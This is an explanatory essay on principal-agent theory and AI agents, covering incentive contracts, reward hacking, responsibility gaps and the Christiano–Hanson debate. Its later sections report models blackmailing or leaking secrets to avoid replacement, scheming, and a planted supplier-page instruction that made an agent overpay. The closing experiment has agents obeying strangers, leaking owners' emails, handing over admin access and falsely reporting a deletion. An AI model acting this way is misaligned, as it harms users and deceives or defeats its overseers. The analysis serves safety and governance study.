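# Principal-agent theory and goal-directed AI: where it fails, and who answers for what AI agents do

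## Principal-agent theory and what it assumes

Principal-agent theory is the part of economics that deals with delegation. One party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, who has some freedom in how to carry it out. The two rarely want exactly the same thing, and the agent usually knows more than the principal about the task and about its own conduct, which economists call information asymmetry. Economists use the theory to work out what delegation costs and how far pay, supervision and penalties can reduce that cost. The standard examples are shareholders who rely on a manager and employers who rely on staff, but the same pattern occurs wherever one party acts for another.

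*Agency Theory* (Zhang and Papagiannidis, 2025) traces principal-agent theory to two independent papers of 1973. The economist Stephen Ross treated delegation as a problem of designing incentives under imperfect information, while Barry Mitnick treated it as a question of authority and control inside organisations and regulatory bodies. Three years later Michael Jensen and William Meckling applied the theory to the business corporation, and their definitions became the classic ones.

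All these writers had in mind human agents, or organisations made up of them. Companies now also sell AI agents, systems that take a goal, plan the steps and act through tools with little supervision. The legal scholar Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the theory describes the problems of such systems well, but that its usual remedies may fail on them. Desai and Riedl (2026), a lawyer and a computer scientist, are more hopeful in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They agree that nobody can discipline software the way an employer disciplines staff, but think software engineers have other controls, some of them stronger. The disagreement depends on what the theory assumes about the agent. Economists leave many of these assumptions unstated because they are nearly always true of people.

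### What delegation costs

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract in which one or more people engage someone else to perform a service for them and delegate some decisions to that person. If both sides pursue their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can respond by spending money on monitoring, which in their usage includes budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as observation. The agent can also spend money on bonding, which means guaranteeing that it will not harm the principal, or will compensate the principal if it does. The agent's decisions will usually still differ from those that would be best for the principal, and the residual loss is the money value of that difference. Agency cost is the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss.

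Suppose a shop owner hires a manager. She pays an accountant to check the books every quarter, and the manager puts down a deposit against missing stock. He still orders from a supplier he likes dealing with, who charges slightly too much. The agency cost is the sum of the accountant's fee, what the manager loses by tying up his deposit, and the overpayment. The owner could stop the overpayment by checking every order herself, but her time would cost more than she saved. Jensen and Meckling therefore regard a manager's failure to maximise a firm's value as perfectly consistent with efficiency. Sensible people accept in advance that delegating will lose them something, so a bad outcome does not by itself show that anyone is to blame.

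A principal can lack information both before and after making a contract. Beforehand, it may not know what kind of agent it is dealing with, a problem economists call hidden information or adverse selection. Zhang and Papagiannidis list the usual remedies: interviews, references, trial assignments, certificates that are hard to fake, and terms that lead applicants to sort themselves. For instance, an apprenticeship that pays little at first and more on completion deters people who do not plan to stay. After the contract, the problem is hidden action, or moral hazard. The principal sees the result but cannot see what the agent did to produce it, or must pay to find out.

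### A contract in numbers

An invented project illustrates hidden action. It is worth 100 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The probability of success is 0.4 if the agent makes no effort and 0.8 if the agent does. For the agent, the fatigue or lost time that effort involves is equivalent to losing 10. The principal learns whether the project succeeded but not whether the agent worked, and cannot infer this from the result because the project can succeed or fail either way. The principal can therefore reward only success, with a bonus b.

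The contract has to satisfy two constraints. First, the agent must accept it, so it must leave the agent at least as well off as walking away, which is worth 0 here. Economists call this the participation constraint:

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0, so b ≥ 12.5

Second, once the contract is in force, the agent must prefer working to idling. This is the incentive constraint:

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b, so b ≥ 25

A bonus of 20 shows why the second constraint is needed. The agent signs, because even idling brings an expected 0.4 × 20 = 8, but then idles, because working would bring only 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6. The principal nets 0.4 × 80 = 32, less than the 40 it would have had with no bonus, because the bonus hasn't made success any more likely. At 25 the agent is indifferent between working and idling, and economists conventionally assume that it then does what the principal wants, since a slightly larger bonus would make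 it prefer to work. The agent's expected gain is 0.8 × 25 − 10 = 10, and the principal nets 0.8 × 75 = 60.

| Arrangement | Chance of success | Agent's expected gain | Principal's expected net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.4 | 0 | 40 |
| Bonus of 20 on success | 0.4 | 8 | 32 |
| Bonus of 25 on success | 0.8 | 10 | 60 |
| Principal can see effort and pays 10 for it | 0.8 | 0 | 70 |
| 15 to the agent on success, 10 from the agent on failure | 0.8 | 0 | 70 |

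The principal loses 10 (70 minus 60) because it cannot see the agent's effort. That is also the most it would pay for an inspection that reliably showed whether the agent had worked. Another way to recover the 10 is to fine the agent for failure, as in the last row. This works only if the agent has 10 to lose and somebody can collect it.

In this example the missing 10 goes to the agent, so the two together lose nothing. With other figures they do. If effort costs 30 instead of 10, the principal must offer a bonus of 75 to make the agent work. That would leave the principal with 0.8 × 25 = 20, so it does better to offer no bonus and take 40. The agent then doesn't work, even though effort would have raised the project's expected value by 40 at a cost of 30, and both sides could have gained.

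The example also leaves out risk. A diligent agent still fails one time in five, and someone with a mortgage will want extra pay for bearing that risk. Zhang and Papagiannidis describe the resulting contracts as second-best, because the principal must trade stronger incentives against the cost of making the agent bear risk. Principals do better with fixed salaries, rules and supervision when conduct is fairly easy to see and results are noisy or slow to arrive. If results are easy to measure and the agent can bear risk, commissions and bonuses work better. But if the principal rewards only what is easy to measure, the agent will neglect the rest.

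### From citizens to the official at the desk

Jensen and Meckling point out that the problem exists in every organisation, including government bureaus, and at every level of management. In a democracy, delegation runs in a chain. Citizens elect a legislature, which passes a statute and funds an agency to carry it out. The head of the agency instructs officials, and an official decides on a particular family's housing claim. Everyone in the middle is an agent to those above and a principal to those below.

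Losses accumulate along such a chain. If each of the three handovers preserved the original intention four times in five, independently of the others, citizens would get what they asked for about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). The figure is only illustrative, but it shows why legislatures work so hard to control agencies through procedure, budgets and hearings.

Bonuses help less in a housing office than in a firm. According to Zhang and Papagiannidis, the theory works best where objectives are clear, outputs are measurable, contracts are enforceable and monitoring is credible. Much public work lacks clear objectives and measurable outputs. A housing office has to be quick, accurate, fair and cheap, and its correct decisions have no market price. It also answers to several principals at once. Zhang and Papagiannidis report that researchers usually recommend weaker incentives in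 such settings and rely more on peer review and other oversight.

When an official gives part of the work to an AI system, the system becomes a new link at the bottom of the chain, usually built by a private company outside it. The family with the housing claim are citizens, so they are among the principals at the top. As claimants, they are also third parties, meaning people who are affected by an agent's act but gave the agent no instructions.

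### What lawyers mean by agency

Lawyers use the words "principal" and "agent" more narrowly. The standard American definition is in § 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). It belongs to a systematic statement of judge-made law that scholars and courts treat as authoritative. Agency arises when one person "manifests assent" to another acting on the first person's behalf and under the first person's control, and the other consents. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. The agent also owes duties of disclosure, care and obedience.

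Agency in law requires both control and fiduciary duty, as DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* explains using the US Supreme Court's decision in *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013). The sponsors of a successful California ballot measure wanted to defend it in federal court after state officials had declined to. The Court held that the sponsors were not agents of the state, because they owed California no fiduciary duties and neither the state nor its citizens controlled how they ran the case. Even so, an economist could well have called them agents of the voters.

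For economists, an agency relationship exists whenever one party's conduct affects another's interests, whereas in law an agent represents the principal and can change the principal's legal position. The two definitions differ most over the corporation, the economists' standard example. Jensen and Meckling say that the relationship between a corporation's stockholders and its manager fits the definition of a pure agency relationship. The Restatement, in a passage that Kolt quotes, denies that the relationship between shareholders and directors is one of "true agency".

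The law of agency also gives third parties a much larger place. A summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) separates the law's inward-looking consequences, the duties that principal and agent owe each other, from its outward-looking ones, which concern everybody the agent deals with. The worked example above involves only two people, but a court case usually involves a third, who signed a contract with the agent or was injured by the agent. Under the American Law Institute's rule in § 7.07, an employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits within the scope of employment. This is vicarious liability, which means liability for another's wrong because of one's relation to them. It does not cover wrongs the employee commits during an independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer's.

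Under a comment to § 1.04 of the Restatement, an AI agent cannot be a legal agent, because a computer program can be neither principal nor agent. Programs are, "at present", instruments of the people who use them. Kolt reads "at present" as leaving room for a different rule later, and notes that legal scholars disagree on the point. Desai and Riedl add that legal agency rests on mutual consent, which software cannot give, however capable it is. The economic theory defines agency more loosely and does not require consent, which is why economists' ideas about agency reached AI long before any court could have applied agency law to it.

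### AI agents and the people around them

Kolt uses "AI agent" for a system that is technically able to plan and execute complex tasks with only limited human involvement. The core is usually a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. Engineers build software around the model, known as scaffolding, that lets the system break a goal into smaller tasks, store and look up information, and operate other programs, from search engines to payment services. For example, a chatbot can propose a holiday itinerary, and an AI agent can also book the flights.

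Such a system is goal-directed in that it chooses and revises its own steps to bring about an outcome. Calling it goal-directed does not imply that it is conscious. OpenAI's first AI agent, Operator, came out in January 2025 and could order groceries or reserve tables through a web browser. By May 2026, as Desai and Riedl note, Anthropic was reporting that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase.

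The broader the task, the more it resembles the delegation that economists study. Kolt borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves almost everything open, including which methods are off limits, when the agent must report back, and whether it may pass work to other agents, human or artificial.

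Several parties might have to answer for what an AI agent does. The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent around it; these may be two different companies. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a hospital or a tax office. Administrators are the deployer's officials or managers who assign tasks to the system and oversee it. They usually do this without knowing how the developer trained the model, and the developer rarely knows what they use it for.

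### Six assumptions

The bonus of 25 works only under certain conditions. Economists state some of them explicitly, but others hold so reliably for human agents that economists seldom write them down. Six of these conditions matter when the agent is a machine.

1. Reward and penalty reach the agent's interests. The bonus changes what the agent does because the agent wants money and dislikes effort. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots need not care about money and will maximise whatever their programmers set them to maximise. He adds that AI agents often fail because they are not competent at an unfamiliar task, and no bonus cures that. Developers do use numerical rewards in training, and these rewards shape how a model behaves. Desai and Riedl warn against taking a low score for something like pain, however, and a score in training is in any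 case no bonus that a deployer can promise for next week's work.

2. The principals are identifiable. Someone must be there for whom success is worth 100. There may be more than one such person: the American Law Institute provides for "coprincipals" who appoint the same agent. But an observer has to be able to say who they are and whose wishes count. An AI agent may work under rules from its developer, settings from its deployer and a request from whoever is typing, and these can conflict.

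3. The agent's preferences precede the contract, and no other party made them. The shop manager liked his agreeable supplier before he met the owner. She takes his tastes as given and designs his pay around them. A developer, by contrast, produces the dispositions of an AI agent in training, and the deployer then receives them ready-made. Kolt cites the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, for whom the gap between the goal that designers specify and the goal they really have creates a principal-agent problem between the designers and their own system. One could try to repair assumption 1 by building in a wish for money. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt also quotes, objects that this would manufacture the very conflict of interest that agency law exists to solve.

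4. The principal can observe or judge enough. It need not see everything. In the example it cannot see effort, but it can tell success from failure, and without that there would be nothing to attach a bonus to. Kolt expects trouble here because AI agents may act at great speed and scale, take steps no person would predict, and do work whose quality is hard to assess. Desai and Riedl think software offers better monitoring than one human can have of another. A human agent with a duty to report can simply keep quiet, they note, whereas engineers can build reporting into a program and leave it little room to disobey. The two positions are compatible up to a point, because a complete log of what an AI agent did is of little use to an administrator who cannot tell whether it was the right thing to do.

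5. An outside institution enforces the terms. Once the project has succeeded, the principal would be 25 better off by refusing to pay. The agent works because it expects that a court would make the principal keep the bargain. Jensen and Meckling acknowledge this in a footnote: police powers stand behind contracts, courts settle disputes, and both affect which contracts people make in the first place.

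6. Someone can make the agent itself answer for its conduct. A legal agent who oversteps its authority may have to perform the contract in person, lose pay it has already earned, owe punitive damages or face prosecution, as Desai and Riedl list. The fine of 10 in the table's last row depends on the same thing. An AI agent today owns nothing that a court could take, and no court can summon it.

The first and sixth assumptions are easy to confuse, but either can fail without the other. A bankrupt manager may dread a fine he cannot pay. A corporation can pay a fine and appear in court, but it cannot dread punishment. Jensen and Meckling insist that a firm is a legal fiction, a meeting point for contracts among individuals, and that it is a mistake to credit it with motives. Penalties on a firm work because they reach its owners and managers. Making an AI agent legally answerable would therefore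 satisfy assumption 6 on paper but would not help with assumption 1, unless the penalty also reached somebody who minded it.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Responsibility for what an AI agent did can mean any of four things. Causal responsibility means only that a person's conduct or a thing's operation contributed to the harm, so a storm can be causally responsible for a flood. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, and most accounts require that the party could have understood what it was doing and could have done otherwise. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty.

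Causation, blame, accountability and liability for a single event can fall on different parties. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI agent to review claims, and the agent wrongly stops a family's payments. The agent's output, the training that produced the agent and the decision to deploy it together caused the harm. An administrator who ignored earlier complaints may deserve the blame. The head of the office has to explain the error to the legislature, perhaps without having known about it, and the office itself may owe the family money. Vicarious liability relies on this separation, since an employer pays for an employee's wrong without having done anything wrong itself.

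Desai and Riedl recount a Canadian case that involved a chatbot rather than a full AI agent. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could have a discount, and the airline refused to honour the offer. When the customer took the airline to a civil tribunal in British Columbia, it argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable.

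A ruling of that kind settles who must pay, but not whether any particular person, at the airline or among those who built the chatbot, deserved blame for the wrong answer. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a harm looks like the product of a decision and yet it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for it. A gap in moral responsibility can remain even when someone is legally liable.

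## The dispute over whether agency economics covers capable AI

Since 2019 economists and AI researchers have argued about whether principal-agent theory can predict what happens when people delegate to AI systems more capable than themselves. The argument began with a forecast by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and a reply by the economist Robin Hanson. They were discussing future systems, but the assumptions they disagreed over already matter for the AI agents companies sell.

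### Modest losses or catastrophe

In the first part of Christiano's forecast, machine learning makes it far easier to reach goals that people can measure quickly, and does much less for other goals. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but Bob can't learn that way whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. As AI systems take over more work, companies increasingly raise their profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints while giving people a false sense of security. In the second part, some systems come to seek influence and become entrenched, until many of them fail at once and humans permanently lose control.

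Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, treats this as a claim about agency. An agent can earn an agency rent, meaning income above the least it would have accepted, because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does. The expected gain of 10 under the bonus of 25 in the previous section is such a rent. Hanson finds it plausible that rents and other agency losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If a principal loses a tenth of that value at every scale, one whose agents produce ten times as much also keeps ten times as much. On his reading, Christiano's argument requires losses to grow so fast that people end up worse off than before, and he knows of no support for that in a very large literature. He adds that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find limited losses. He imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing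 a minister to manage the kingdom, and doubts that the child would do worse with a cleverer one. In his view, anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to make the case.

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong replied with examples of real child monarchs. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to the protector who became Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Armstrong argues that economists study settings where strong institutions punish agents who go too far (assumption 5), and that agents betray their principals completely when they can get away with it. Whether institutions could detect and punish abuses by powerful AI is a separate question, and he thinks nobody should count on them to do so.

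A reader objected that Armstrong had picked out the monarchs who fell. A useful test would compare how often child and adult rulers lost their thrones, but nobody in the exchange had the figures. Another commenter raised a stronger objection to Hanson's side, pointing out that a model in which every agent is already perfectly rational cannot compare a clever agent with a cleverer one. The modest losses in such a model are therefore no evidence about what happens as agents improve.

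*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) partly supports Hanson. In its account, a principal should compare the results she expects from the problems she would face with those she expects from the problems the agent would face. A capable agent with slightly wrong aims may be worth having because it can reach better opportunities. But its abilities may also lead it into worse problems than the principal would have met, which can make it a bad choice.

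### What agency rents measure

In 2020 the researchers Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked Christiano whether his forecast implied enormous agency rents. He said it did not, because he expects AI systems to earn ordinary rents and do most of the damage later, when they use the influence they have built up. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an employee who spends her wages on a gun and later shoots her employer. Economists would not count the shooting as an agency rent. Evidence that rents are usually modest has little bearing on Christiano's forecast, because rents exclude most of the harm he expects.

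Carlier and Davidson also considered a different kind of catastrophe, in which an AI system pursues its assigned task by disastrous means that nobody foresaw. That loss does fall within the agency relationship, but economists' models are of little help in analysing it, because the modeller normally lists the agent's possible actions at the start and assumes that the principal knows the list. Carlier and Davidson searched widely and consulted specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also warn that the models are brittle, because a small change in how effort affects results can completely change the best contract. A finding about sales staff may therefore not apply to another job, and is even less likely to apply to an AI system.

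Hanson replied that people can make this complaint about any theory. He argued that real employers are often unaware of what their staff could do, and that economists would have had good reason to model this if it mattered much. Carlier and Davidson reported that the economists they spoke to saw little to learn from models of unaware principals, because the conclusions follow almost directly from what the modeller assumes the principal has overlooked. Hanson answered that supply and demand is just as simple and still useful. He is right that simplicity is no defect, but the size of the loss in a model of an unaware principal depends on which unforeseen action the modeller puts in, so neither side can use the result as evidence of how large the loss would be.

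Another objection was to the idea of agency rent itself. Carlier and Davidson first wrote that AI agents would inevitably earn these rents. A reader, Wei Dai, asked why competition would not remove them, since rival agents could offer to work for less. To him, rents that last only because there are few competitors sounded more like monopoly rents, the extra income of a supplier without rivals. Carlier and Davidson changed "inevitably" to "could", but still held that agency rents come from imperfect monitoring.

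The numbers in the previous section show when each side is right. Even if a hundred rivals offer to work for a bonus of 20 instead of 25, the principal should turn them all down, because anyone hired on those terms will idle. Competition cannot remove the rent while agents have nothing to lose. If they can each put 10 at risk, the contract with a fine for failure reduces the rent to zero. So this rent comes from hidden effort and the agent's lack of money together, and can exist without a monopoly.

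An AI agent has no money either, but it has no use for the 10. Its developer receives whatever the deployer pays, and competition between developers can push that price down.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares a reward function, the rule that assigns numbers to a system's behaviour in training, to an incomplete contract. A complete contingent contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people fail to think of some circumstances, find others too expensive to draft for, and leave out terms that a court could not verify. Developers face similar limits when they write a reward function. They overlook side effects, run out of time, or want something that no known technique can teach. They may also leave gaps on purpose and plan to revise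 the rewards later, as businesses leave terms open for renegotiation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a reward function will always be incomplete, however good the engineers are.

They illustrate this with a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't take the vase into account. A human worker whose contract pays only per box will walk around the vase. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or damage her reputation, and she would feel ashamed. Lawyers would say that law and custom add implied terms to her contract. She can also judge when those terms no longer apply, for instance if the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need.

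These implied terms rely on both assumptions 1 and 5, because the community can penalise the breakage and the worker cares about the penalties. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think external penalties such as damages or dismissal would be hard to apply to an AI system. They see more promise in copying internal penalties. Developers might train a system to predict what a community would judge wrongful and to treat that prediction as a loss. They present this as a research programme rather than a tested method.

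Language models are trained on a great deal of text about vases, so developers today start from a better position than that robot's designers did. The gap remains for rules that nobody has written down for the model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an AI agent doesn't automatically have an organisation's standards of conduct, and faces no real consequences for breaking them even when it has been given them. A new clerk in a housing office soon learns from colleagues to telephone tenants before stopping a payment, but an AI agent will have that rule only if an administrator thinks to write it down.

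### An agent that follows the wrong score

Suppose a city council uses an AI agent to handle complaints. The agent can get the problem fixed (action A), which is worth 80 to the council, or send a warm reply and close the file (action B), which is worth 40. The developer trained the agent on ratings that people gave immediately after reading a reply, and on those ratings A scores 80 and B scores 90. The agent therefore picks B, and the council gets 40 less from every complaint than it would from A.

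The administrator could correct this cheaply if the agent were a human employee. Suppose the employee gets 80 units of satisfaction from A and 90 from B, and the administrator can see which she chooses. A bonus of 11 for choosing A raises it to 91, so she switches, and the council nets 69 instead of 40. No bonus, however large, would change the AI agent's choice, because its score contains no term for bonuses. The developer could solve the problem by scoring B below 80, but doesn't bear the council's loss of 40 and may not know about it.

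The agent in this example cares only about the score. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for training that also instils some of what the principal really wants. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting gaps in the scoring without doing what the principal intended. They use λ for the weight that the score has in the agent's behaviour, and 1 − λ for the weight of the principal's true objective. Applied to the complaints, this gives

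A: 80λ + 80(1 − λ) = 80

B: 90λ + 40(1 − λ) = 40 + 50λ

The agent picks B only if λ is above 0.8. A flawed score can therefore be harmless when the agent must choose between two quite different actions and has learned enough of the real aim.

In Wang and Huang's own model, the outcome is worse because the agent divides limited effort among many qualities and the score covers only some of them. They prove that unscored qualities never get more effort than they should and in standard cases get less, and that the total value is always below the best possible. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom established the underlying result for human agents in 1991.

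In an invented example, two equally valuable qualities each equal the square root of the effort spent on them, and the score counts only the first, at its true value. Total value is highest when effort is divided equally. With λ at 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the scored quality, and total value falls by about 5%. With λ at 0.9, it spends 99% there, and the loss is about 23%. However large λ becomes, the loss cannot exceed about 29%, because the neglected quality cannot fall below zero. Real losses can go further, since an AI agent that deletes a tenant database leaves its principal worse off than having no agent at all.

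Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as developers give agents more tools, because every pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred tools form 4,950, and few developers will expand their tests at that rate. The share of qualities under test will therefore shrink, but the untested ones may not matter much, since the argument is based on the number of qualities and not their importance.

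Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model what can happen without a floor. Their agent understands its environment and maximises a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They state conditions under which almost any such objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to a worse result than random behaviour would. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. An incompetent agent is safer because, for example, if it submitted random changes to the software of an electricity grid, it would rarely get any accepted. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

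Hanson said he had not seen a model like this one, in which a more capable agent is more dangerous. The model depends on an agent that optimises almost perfectly and an objective that nobody revises. Developers do revise objectives, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most recorded examples of reward hacking have been benign. Their theorem shows that catastrophe is consistent with a formal theory of delegation, but it doesn't establish how close any existing system is to meeting the conditions.

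### Whether an AI agent needs interests of its own

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that the economics applies directly to systems in which one AI agent assigns subtasks to others. Each of these other agents works from its own instructions and documents, and the supervisor can't take in everything they have read. Nobody can fully interpret a model's internal calculations, and the reasoning it writes out may not be the reasoning that produced its answer. As evidence of conflicting goals, Rauba and colleagues cite simulations in which Anthropic tested models from several developers. In at least some cases, models from every developer resorted to acts such as blackmail or leaking secrets when that was the only way to avoid being replaced or to achieve their goals.

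Rauba and colleagues use this to classify scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the principal does not share. Concealing misconduct while at work is moral hazard, and behaving well under testing in order to be trusted and deployed is adverse selection. The distinction is useful because moral hazard calls for better monitoring, while adverse selection calls for tests that are harder to fool. Economists also have two general tools for such problems, restricting what the agent can bring about and paying it to act well. Restrictions are easy to apply to software. Payment requires something the agent wants, and Rauba and colleagues admit that the idea of a contract between a person and a language model is "ill-defined".

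*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes rewarding agents with extra resources and wider permissions once someone has verified a result. Carlier and Davidson had similarly suggested that computing power could take the place of a wage. It is hard to tell such an incentive from a restriction. An agent without permission to spend money can't spend it, whether or not it wants the permission, so good behaviour under such a scheme doesn't prove that the agent is responding to the reward. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* also anticipates that an agent may learn to optimise the review score instead of the task, as the council's complaints agent already does.

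*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) starts from the opposite premise, that an AI agent has no interests of its own, so it has no wish for leisure or perks and incentive pay "has no purchase" on it. The agent still departs from what the principal wants because the written objective is incomplete, the agent acts on information the principal never sees, and the principal sees results without the steps that led to them. In one example of such an agency loss, a manufacturer lets an AI agent place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. A supplier's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

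Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that monitoring and built-in limits are the remedies that remain, and they offer a formula for how much to monitor. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β the extent to which errors spread. The expected cost per action is

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

With c = 10, h = 3 and β = 1.5, reviewing everything costs 10 per action and reviewing nothing costs 7.5. The cheapest policy, reviewing about 22% of actions, costs about 7.3. If the expected harm is at least the cost of a review, the principal should review everything. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that nobody has yet measured these quantities for a real system.

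LaCroix (2026) writes in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that conflicting goals between humans are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a principal-agent problem. They are not sufficient because, in idealised economic theory, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes the agent serve her anyway. They are not necessary because an agent who shares the principal's goals can still do something she doesn't want if the two have different information.

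LaCroix extends only part of the claim to AI. He thinks that AI agents have no inherent values, but that a badly specified objective can create an agency problem on its own. In the case of the council's complaints, for example, the administrator may know everything about actions A and B, watch the agent choose, and still get B. Full information solves the problem between humans only because the principal can pay or penalize the agent based on what she sees.

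Rauba and colleagues and Darapaneni and colleagues disagree about whether AI agents have goals of their own, but much of the theory doesn't depend on the answer. Wang and Huang need only assume that an agent behaves as if it were maximising something. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) assumes even less. It defines a failure called adversarial delegation, in which a personal AI agent with information that a user is rich recommends more expensive products on average, although the user never asked it to. A researcher can test for this by comparing recommendations, without taking a view on what the agent intends. Phelps and Ranson also studied behaviour alone, in a 2023 experiment they described in a comment on Hanson's post. They found that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, overrode their principal's objectives in a simple shopping task.

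The disagreement matters for monitoring because an agent that merely follows a bad score will leave an accurate record of what it did, while one that acts to avoid replacement may keep the damaging parts out of the record.

### What remains without assumptions 1, 3 and 5

Without these assumptions, rewards and penalties do not reach the agent, its preferences come from a developer, and no outside institution can enforce an agreement with it. Only some of the theory's results depend on these assumptions.

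| Result for human agents | What becomes of it for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| A large enough bonus makes the agent choose what the principal prefers | Fails, because the deployer cannot change what the agent responds to |
| With full information, a contract can overcome conflicting goals | Fails, because observation alone does not change the agent's choice |
| Delegation usually leaves some residual loss | Holds, even if the agent has no interests of its own |
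| Agents neglect what nobody measures | Holds, but the developer's measures in training do the damage |
| A principal should monitor until another check costs more than it saves | Holds, but only for checks that lead to a correction |
| Agency losses are usually modest | Unproven, because it relies on institutions that punish and on a known list of actions |

A shop manager who expects an audit in March behaves better in January because he fears what the auditor will find. A later check does not deter an AI agent that has no such fear. The manufacturer's monthly review could prevent a forty-first bad order, but it did not deter the first forty. Deployers therefore gain more from checking such an agent's actions in advance and limiting what it can do than they would with human staff.

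Incentives still work on the developer. A developer is a company that wants money, had its own interests before it signed the contract, and can be taken to court, so all three assumptions hold for its contract with the deployer. The council can't pay its AI agent 11 to choose action A, but it can offer the developer up to 40 per complaint to correct the score, or make payment depend on problems actually getting fixed. Either way, the council has to notice that B is worth only 40 and be able to prove it in court if the developer disagrees. An administrator who signs without asking how the developer scored the agent gives up the only incentive that could have worked. The contract must also cover later versions of the system, since, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) observes, an AI agent is not fixed when work is delegated to it.

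## An experiment in which AI agents obeyed strangers

Many AI agents read messages from people they do not work for, such as customers or anyone who sends an email. In early 2026, researchers, many of them at Northeastern University in Boston, gave several AI agents email and chat accounts and invited colleagues to mislead the agents. The agents often did what strangers asked, even when it harmed the person they were supposed to serve. Other researchers have since used the results to argue that an AI agent has no single principal.

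### Two weeks with six AI agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents running on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a memory, a schedule and a computer's tools. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instruction files.

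Every agent had an owner, the researcher who had configured it and could change its permissions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers probed the agents and tried to make them misbehave. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases, most of them failures, and five more in which the agents resisted these attempts. They wanted to show that certain weaknesses exist and did not estimate how common those weaknesses are.

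In one case, a researcher who did not own an agent called Ash pressed it for help with some lost emails and said time was running out. Ash sent the researcher a list of 124 emails, with senders and subject lines, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher. When the researcher asked for the contents, Ash also sent the full text of nine emails that did not concern the researcher. In another case, an agent called Jarvis refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in its owner's email, but then forwarded the whole email, including the number, bank details and medical information. The researchers had invented these details for the test.

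Other failures damaged the agents or wasted their owners' resources. A stranger posing as Ash's owner in a new conversation got the agent to delete its memory files and hand over administrative access. A stranger told two agents to keep answering each other, and they did so for at least nine days. After promising a stranger to keep a secret, Ash wiped its own email setup to delete the message containing it. Ash then reported success, although the message was still in the mailbox on the email company's server.

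The agents also refused many requests. One would not forge a sender's address, another would not alter stored emails, and one would not pass malicious instructions to other agents, even when a researcher disguised the instructions as a system update. One agent warned another that the same researcher had made a suspicious request to both of them. Two agents received an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents dismissed the email. They were right, but they had checked the claim by asking that Discord account, whose answer would have been unreliable if an impostor had controlled it.

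Agents on both models complied with strangers' requests, but the experiment cannot show which model was safer because the researchers did not run the same tests on both. It also provides little evidence about how agents behave when they work independently for long periods, because people prompted most of what these agents did and OpenClaw's scheduling often broke down. The owners had also given the agents far more access than a careful organisation would.

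### Who the principals were

In most of these cases an observer could easily identify the principals, as assumption 2 requires. Ash had a named owner, and the researcher who received the 124 emails was a third party. Everyone in the laboratory knew this, but Ash did not act accordingly.

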